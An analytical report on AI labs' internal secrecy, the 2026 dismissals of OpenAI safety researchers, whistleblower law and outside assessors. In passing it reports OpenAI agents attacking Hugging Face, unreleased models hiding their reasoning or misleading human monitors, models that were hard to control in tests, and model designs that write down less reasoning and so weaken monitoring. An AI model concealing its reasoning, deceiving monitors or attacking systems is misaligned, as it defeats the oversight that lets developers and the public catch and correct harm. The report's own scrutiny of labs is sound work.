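Most of the public evidence of AI labs restricting what their staff know concerns OpenAI. Since 2024 it has limited access to some projects, investigated leaks and dismissed at least five researchers whom it accused of leaking or mishandling information. Intruders have broken into its systems more than once, so security may have motivated each of these steps.

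### Information tenting

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which lets only employees cleared for a project see its code and data or discuss it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI did this while developing o1, its first reasoning model. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company also vetted staff more closely, installed fingerprint scanners and cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though managers later began giving people access to only the parts they needed.

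The Financial Times attributed the changes to fear of espionage. OpenAI reportedly sped them up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, which OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's output. This suspicion does not fully explain tenting, because OpenAI was already restricting access to o1 in 2024. Training one model on another's output (distillation) also requires no help from an insider, since any customer can collect the output. OpenAI said the measures were not a response to a specific incident.

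OpenAI's likeliest motive was protecting trade secrets, since rivals badly wanted to know how o1 worked and neither account lists safety findings among the restricted information. The timing would also fit defensive secrecy, because 2024 was the year of the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements and of the open letter, but what OpenAI restricted is better evidence of its motive than the timing. Whatever the motive, a safety researcher without clearance could not have reported a fault in o1 or helped to correct it. Restricting access also hurt OpenAI by slowing work between teams, as it hurt the firm in the earlier worked example, which lost 15.

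### Employees who wanted tighter access

Some OpenAI employees thought the company restricted access too little. In a Reuters investigation from November 2026, carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the company said that employees had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees who took their concerns to senior leaders and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

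Reuters and the Financial Times seem to describe different parts of the company. OpenAI told Reuters that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository did not contain model weights. Tenting probably covered a few prized projects, while much of the other work stayed open.

OpenAI's managers apparently left much of the code open to staff for years because restrictions would have slowed the work, even though employees were asking for restrictions for security reasons. This weighs against the idea that OpenAI had long been trying to keep its staff uninformed, because managers with that aim could have used those requests as an excuse.

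The security threat to OpenAI was real, as an outsider broke into the company in early 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders told the staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public, because the break-in had not affected users' or partners' data. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed that the intruder had no ties to a foreign government and posed no risk to national security. The press reported the break-in only in July 2024. It thus seems to have stayed out of the news for over a year even though the whole company knew, which suggests that each employee was very unlikely to disclose it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements may have contributed.

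OpenAI made a larger effort to tighten access after another break-in. In July 2026, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly. In August, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, one source told Reuters. OpenAI was also under scrutiny that month over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it had some reason to fear disclosure too. Still, we would expect a company worried about intruders to assign engineers to secure its internal systems.

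On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. The charge is unproven, but it gives OpenAI a good reason to limit what employees can search for. It cannot explain why OpenAI tented o1 two years earlier. It also doesn't explain the leak inquiry OpenAI began in September, unless the company had found the device well before the arrest.

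### The dismissals of 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two were alleged to have leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than humans. In 2023 he had written a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which warned how easily China could infiltrate the company, and given it to some board members after a break-in at the company.

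Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him for raising these concerns, which the company denies. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he says all he shared was a harmless brainstorming document, which he gave to three outside researchers. If OpenAI dismissed him for the memo, it punished him for asking it to guard its secrets better, so security cannot have been the reason. If it dismissed him for sharing the document, it was enforcing the sort of control he had called for.

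### The inquiry into the Astra leak

The dismissals of October 2026 followed a disagreement about how much of a model's reasoning humans should be able to see. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, gives staff a partial view of why a model acts a certain way. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper arguing that labs should preserve it. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, some AI researchers were discussing designs that would reason for longer but write down fewer steps.

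The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reproduces. It gives roughly this sequence:

1. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for labs to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
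2. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to.
3. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and named Korbak to the team working with it. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and also on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
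4. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused".
5. Within weeks, OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker and wanted to read the researchers' Signal conversations with him.
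6. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set these chats to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. The deleted messages do not establish whether anyone leaked, because people may set messages to disappear either to hide a leak or to protect them if a phone is stolen. Korbak calls using disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

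### The reasons OpenAI gave

The researchers say that OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. The table draws on their accounts to the Journal and their public posts. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ, describes both.

| Researcher | What OpenAI told them, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
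| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

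OpenAI's spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which leaves it unclear what she had done wrong.

The three researchers said in their open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees that they had acted within "the working norms of the time". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they claimed to have coordinated with board members and top executives about their outside contacts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit embedded assessors, to preserve humans' ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers continue talking to outside experts.

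OpenAI first said that the three researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It also alleged a pattern of misconduct. In a longer statement on 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the letter on outside assessors and monitoring. It did not accuse the three of being The Information's source or say what the further breach was.

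### Evidence about OpenAI's motive

The kind of information a company protects is often a good clue to its motive, but it helps little when an AI lab protects a model's architecture. The architecture is among a lab's most valuable trade secrets, and it is also important safety information if it determines whether humans can follow the model's reasoning. An employee could hardly warn an outsider that an architecture makes this reasoning difficult to follow without revealing something a competitor would like to know.

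Like OpenAI, Anthropic treated information about model architectures as unusually sensitive, which makes the commercial motive more plausible. Anthropic promised METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but excluded model architectures because it considered the risk of leaks high.

All three dismissed researchers worked on safety and were outspoken, which looks suspicious, but a rule about outside contacts will catch safety researchers more often than other staff even if the company enforces it fairly, because talking to outside experts is a normal part of safety research. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom have used an unapproved channel to talk to outsiders, and 2,000 other technical staff, 20 of whom have. If it dismisses three of these 50 people at random, there is about a 21% chance that all three work on safety, although safety researchers make up less than 5%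 of its technical staff. An inquiry that began with Greenblatt's contacts would be even more likely to lead to safety researchers.

OpenAI had also tolerated much public criticism from them. The blog thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang signed a petition to slow AI development, but by her count 1,385 others did too, and she guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading labs. It is very unlikely that signing it was enough to get someone dismissed.

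On the other hand, OpenAI had itself put two of the researchers in the position it later criticised. It had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and Balesni says it had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. If they broke rules in doing so, the company could have described the rules and the breach without revealing any secrets. It may have had legal or privacy reasons for saying so little, but without those details outsiders cannot check whether the punishment was proportionate.

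A comparison with other employees would be more revealing. OpenAI's investigators interviewed more than three people, and if Korbak is right about Silicon Valley, plenty of engineers also use disappearing messages. The case for retaliation would be much stronger if OpenAI merely warned employees who had used Signal in similar ways but had not criticised its safety decisions, and weak if it dismissed them too. On the present evidence, the leak inquiry had a believable security reason, but OpenAI has not given enough information to show that the dismissals had one.

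### Legal protection for talking to outsiders

The researchers' contacts with Greenblatt and METR were probably not protected disclosures, because SB 53 covers reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that would protect disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one. He reserved judgment on whether the dismissals were right. The federal bill would not have protected these contacts either, because it does not list private groups as recipients.

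Their warnings inside OpenAI are a better basis for a legal claim. The three say they raised concerns about designs that could make models harder to understand or control, and Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the statute protects reports of catastrophic risks as well as legal violations. The researchers could argue that a model that hides its reasoning might evade its developer's control, which is one of the risks SB 53 lists. But a court might consider the danger too remote because the design was still under discussion.

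If they showed that a warning was protected and had contributed to their dismissal, SB 53's burden of proof would put pressure on OpenAI to explain the breach of trust in detail. The case could still take years. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that lawsuits under SB 53 will be expensive and slow, partly because the statute is vague about remedies.

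The federal bill would make internal warnings easier to protect. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who reveals that a model fosters emotional dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes. That disclosure would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but would meet the federal bill's test of a substantial and specific danger to public health. A warning that a lab is losing its ability to monitor its models might well meet that test too.

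No lawsuit or formal complaint by the three appears to have become public. On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer.

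They also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. If the report is accurate, the internal warnings gave the executives a chance to prevent the attack, but they prioritized the release schedule.

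California's Attorney General has subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several labs. These inquiries concern AI safety and cybersecurity in general, but they could turn up internal messages about the dismissals.

### Fear of speaking and continued disclosures

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and afraid to raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worries employees will be too scared to tell outside auditors the truth. These are second-hand claims from people in dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that could test them. Current employees' public silence is weak evidence either way, since they might be afraid, satisfied with OpenAI's explanation or following instructions not to comment.

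Their claims are still plausible because employees cannot tell which contacts are safe. As LawAI argued about confidentiality agreements, people who cannot predict how a rule will apply may well stay silent. The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In its statement of 9 October, the company said many researchers already did so productively, but it gave no such rules. A company that wanted only to protect its trade secrets would have good reason to publish them, because they would prevent accidental leaks without deterring permitted conversations.

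The dismissals did not stop disclosures to the press. In August, before the inquiry began, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had quoted a source describing "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". On 24 November, nearly eight weeks after the dismissals, Axios published a much longer account based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources claimed that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also claimed that staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

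OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

Axios's account shows that many people were still willing to talk, but the dismissals may have deterred others. If 60 people would have talked before the dismissals and only 30 afterwards, Axios would still have had more than two dozen sources. Some of the sources work at or know about Anthropic, which had not dismissed anyone in this dispute, and some may have spoken before October.

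The account also doesn't contradict Korbak, who was talking about contacts with outside safety groups and concerns raised inside the company. An employee who fears using those routes may prefer to talk anonymously to a journalist, which is harder for the company to trace. That would be a poor result for everyone, because newspaper readers can't check a claim against a lab's records or advise on a remedy, as a METR researcher can.

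Insiders' accounts may soon matter more. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios's sources described a debate about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Outsiders can test a released model and compare the results with the lab's claims, but nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model comes from the lab, its staff and whichever assessors it admits.

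### Other labs

In late October 2026, the start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Such a delay doesn't reduce what employees know, so it is easier to explain by fear of theft than by fear of whistleblowers.

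Google's experience also shows that theft by insiders is a real danger. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former employee, arrested in 2024, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. A single theft like this could justify restrictions on thousands of honest employees.

Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer sued Elon Musk's xAI in June 2026. He claims the company fired him in retaliation for repeatedly raising concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok. If his claims are true, xAI lowered its exposure by punishing someone who spoke up, which whistleblower laws are meant to prevent.

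None of these accounts covers how Google DeepMind or Meta treats AI safety researchers, and those labs may not behave like OpenAI.

OpenAI's dispute with Apple shows how a company's view of employee surveillance can depend on whether it is the one doing it. On 27 November 2026, OpenAI accused Apple of learning its plans through an employee who joined OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI also objected in the filing that Apple continued to access former employees' personal devices and accounts after they left. Two months earlier, OpenAI's own security staff had asked researchers to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI asked current employees, whereas it accuses Apple of monitoring people who had left, but an employee who expects either kind of search has a reason to keep less evidence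 of a safety problem on a personal phone.

### Written records at AI labs

None of these accounts describes an AI lab telling researchers to write less down. Reuters's sources instead complained that too much research documentation at OpenAI was available to too many people. Balesni also posted the link to Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel that included the chief scientist, and he and some colleagues put their own proposal in writing. This suggests that safety concerns at OpenAI left some written records at least until the summer of 2026. This evidence does not show what happened in meetings, or whether staff have become more guarded since October.

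If the three researchers are right, OpenAI avoided writing down its reasons for the dismissals. Employers often do this to reduce their legal risk, since a former employee can use a written reason in court. The practice differs from failing to record a safety decision.

A change in how models reason could remove more evidence than any instruction to staff. OpenAI's researchers used the models' chains of thought to work out how hundreds of agents had come to attack Hugging Face. If a later model did most of its reasoning without writing it down, its developers would have much less to examine after a similar incident, and a whistleblower would have much less to show an official. The Information reported that the aim of Astra's technique was better performance, and OpenAI says it continues to invest in monitoring. A lab that adopted such a design for performance would lose many of the same records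 as a lab practising defensive secrecy, even though secrecy was not its aim.

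## AI labs: published reporting policies and outside assessors

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped contract terms that silenced former employees, published policies for handling internal reports, and given outside assessors access to some of their systems. Former employees' disclosures clearly prompted OpenAI to change its contracts. The labs' reasons for giving assessors access are less clear, because by the autumn of 2026 they also faced investigations, political pressure and a series of accidents with their own models.

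### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and forbade them to mention that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Because OpenAI was private, employees could normally cash out this stake only through sales the company organised, and its documents also let it exclude former employees from those sales.

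Sam Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Six days after the original article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also said it was releasing them from the promise, unless the company had made a matching promise to them.

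In July, the press reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders were concerned that the terms seemed to require staff to get OpenAI's permission before going to a regulator. The complaint also alleged that employees had to waive their right to SEC awards. Either term would probably have broken Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar staff from going to regulators, and no penalty appears to have followed. That October, OpenAI published its policy for handling employees' concerns.

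OpenAI dropped its threat to employees' equity before the SEC complaint became public, so bad press and staff anger are more likely to have caused the change than fear of the SEC. The October policy came after the complaint, when the company had more reason to reassure officials.

This is good evidence that a disclosure can make a lab correct itself, but weaker evidence of deterrence, which requires a company to act before anyone reports it. OpenAI had held the power to cancel equity for at least 13 months, and the arrangement began to fail only when Daniel Kokotajlo proved willing to give up his.

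Anthropic's behaviour that summer is closer to deterrence. In July 2024 an outside critic alleged that Anthropic, too, had asked people to sign secret promises not to criticise the company. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied that Anthropic had never tied such promises to equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. If his date is right, Anthropic began changing its contracts about two weeks after the Vox article and before anyone had publicly accused it. The date comes only from Anthropic, which announced the change after the accusation.

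### What the reporting policies promise

Anthropic made its own commitments on internal reports in October 2024, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. The table compares them with the policy that OpenAI published the same month and the reporting routes it had described that June:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
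| Who receives reports | Channels run through the legal team | The executive responsible for the safety policy |
| Anonymity | Anonymous hotline | Staff may report anonymously |
| Protection for mistaken reports | General promises with few specific guarantees | A promise of no retaliation that does not mention mistakes |
| Route to the board | A safety committee led by directors | Directors receive reports about the responsible executive |
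| Outside recipients | Staff may go to regulators | Contracts may not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly |

Both labs assigned people with a conflict of interest to receive reports. Transformer points out that OpenAI's lawyers would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. At Anthropic, the executive who received complaints about the safety policy also helped decide whether models satisfied it. Sending complaints about that executive to directors deals with the most obvious problem, but an employee might still hesitate to tell the executive that a recent decision was wrong.

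Anthropic's commitment was also narrow, because it covered only breaches of the company's own policy. An employee worried about a danger the policy had overlooked would have had to use another route. But the commitment went further than SB 53 in allowing outside criticism.

A company's promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. AIWI explains that before laws such as SB 53, someone who reported a breach of a lab's safety policy could sue over retaliation only if that policy gave individuals rights they could enforce in court. OpenAI's staff had particular reason to want such rights, since most could be fired without cause and stood to lose large future payouts.

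Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish a full whistleblowing policy. The Information later reported that OpenAI had updated its policy after similar steps by Anthropic, and judged that OpenAI had gone further than Anthropic. SB 53 now requires both labs to run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees, so the contents of their policies are no longer entirely voluntary.

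Their support for legal protection has been less consistent. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills with whistleblower clauses, arguing that the clauses could expose trade secrets. Anthropic criticised the whistleblower provisions of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, but eventually supported the bill. It openly backed SB 53, which protects a narrower group of workers and sets a higher threshold for what they may disclose. This is consistent with Anthropic wanting some legal protection for whistleblowers but less exposure than SB 1047 would have created.

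### Labs without a published policy

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies in AIWI's campaign to have published its reporting policy. Anthropic has since published its own, but no other major AI lab appears to have done so by late 2026. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs. One company, which AIWI has declined to name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

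A reporting policy contains procedures rather than trade secrets, so security is a poor reason for keeping it private. Publishing it could help even the lab's own staff. One insider told AIWI that they knew little about their company's procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". If the policy is on a public website, employees can read it without revealing their interest.

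None of the six companies had published figures on how often staff used their reporting channels or what happened to the reports, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have done so since. SB 53's yearly summaries from 2027 will cover reports to California's Attorney General, so they may not provide these figures. Until the labs publish them, outsiders can compare the labs' written policies but not how well they work.

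### METR's access to Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with access to some of its internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised that Anthropic would admit embedded assessors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, says the assessors should be able to speak directly to employees, verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents.

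Anthropic gave the first such access to METR and announced it on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes a rule that lets Anthropic's staff share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

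Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other assessors have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

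*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says Reuters had revealed earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what assessors could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Press attention may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have conceded the point before the first story appeared.

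METR's presence should make secrecy less attractive to Anthropic. In the earlier worked example, a firm gained 6.7 by confining its misconduct to ten people, each with a 2% chance of reporting it. If six assessors also knew, and were just as likely to report it, the chance of exposure would rise from 18% to 28%, and the firm would lose 2.6 instead. The effect could be larger, because people employed to find and publish problems should be more likely to speak than insiders chosen for their loyalty. But the assessors would have to find out about the misconduct first, and the ten insiders would have strong reasons not to tell them.

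The exception for legal privilege is ordinary, but it could allow defensive secrecy. Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to do sensitive work under privilege. If an AI lab held a dispute over a test result under privilege, the assessors might never see it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and METR would be well placed to notice if privileged discussions became unusually common.

### When a lab removes the evidence

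METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

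METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, though they cannot check METR's reasoning.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said revealing the cause of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The reason is plausible, but a lab that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same one. McCandlish also said the project was separate from the embedded programme. If Anthropic keeps to the programme's narrower grounds for redaction, METR's later reports should contain more evidence.

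METR has already contradicted Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. If an employee had raised the same objection internally, it might have changed nothing, and outsiders would probably not have heard of it.

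### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman responded to Amodei's promise on the same day by pledging that OpenAI would also give outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce studies how AI systems behave and how well developers test them, and Goodfire examines the internal workings of models. The table sets their terms beside METR's arrangement at Anthropic:

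| Assessor | What it may see | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools like those of the company's risk teams, and what staff share | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic may redact agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI may withhold material for security, commercial or technical reasons, and chooses which staff take part | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
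| METR at OpenAI | Intermediate versions of a model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | One large training run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Only material and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems, which OpenAI has not defined | Focus on monitoring and debugging training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

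The agreements also differ in length. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and another eight weeks are planned for early 2027. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Months of access would have helped, though the amount of material might still have required automated analysis.

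Critics say the assessments are worth doing but break Altman's pledge. The blog thezvi points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack and that none of the four projects tests whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI said in a footnote that METR's work there would be narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, the lab can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team.

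Assessors' lack of Slack access could matter more than the restrictions on documents, because informal messages may show disagreements that a formal safety report's authors left out. Defensive secrecy usually affects the formal record first, so an assessor who sees only that record would have trouble detecting it.

OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Anthropic also says no standards exist. The lack of standards is a fair defence of starting small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised something larger. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to retreat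 from.

Neither company's assessors are completely independent, because the labs choose them and can decline to invite them back. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

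### What employees may tell an assessor

A worried employee could find an assessor working on site easier to approach than a government office, because the assessor understands the technical problem and can often check it against the lab's records. But OpenAI's terms make this risky. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so OpenAI would know who had a concern before Apollo knew much about it.

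Even when Apollo is allowed to speak to someone, it cannot freely publish what it hears. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo must either get formal confirmation from OpenAI or establish the information independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Some check of this kind is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken and a company should be able to correct an error before publication. But asking for confirmation can identify the employee if only a few people knew the fact. Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI a reason to answer, but if OpenAI still refuses, readers may learn little beyond the refusal.

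OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. At Anthropic, METR can hear from staff much more freely, but that alone does not make its conversations confidential. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

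Legal protection for such conversations is doubtful at both labs, as it was for the dismissed researchers' outside contacts. The labs could remove much of the risk by promising in their published policies not to punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions honestly. OpenAI especially needs to do this because, according to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

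### Other pressures on the labs

Fear of whistleblowers was at most one of several reasons for admitting outside assessors. The agents' attack on Hugging Face became public because Hugging Face disclosed it, and other incidents followed. In September, both labs had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which committed them to independent assessment. OpenAI cited this commitment when it announced its agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

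The same article reports that California sued OpenAI that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit cannot have prompted the talks with assessors, since Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, says the two sides were already negotiating access the week he left. But the lawsuit may have encouraged OpenAI to announce the result.

Competition between the labs seems to have mattered too. Altman made his pledge the day Amodei published his essay, and OpenAI revised its reporting policy after Anthropic took similar steps. Such rivalry can spread a good practice quickly, but it gives labs more credit for the announcement than for the detailed terms, which could explain why OpenAI delivered less in November than it had promised in September.

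Investors may also influence the labs. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when METR carried out its review, and a company in that position has reason to show that outsiders have examined its risks. Shareholder representatives have called on Google to improve its whistleblowing systems, according to AIWI.

### Fear of losing researchers

Labs may also change because they fear losing employees. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, taking years of knowledge with them. This gave OpenAI's staff power in November 2023, when more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. He returned within days. AIWI argues more generally that good internal channels make employees more loyal.

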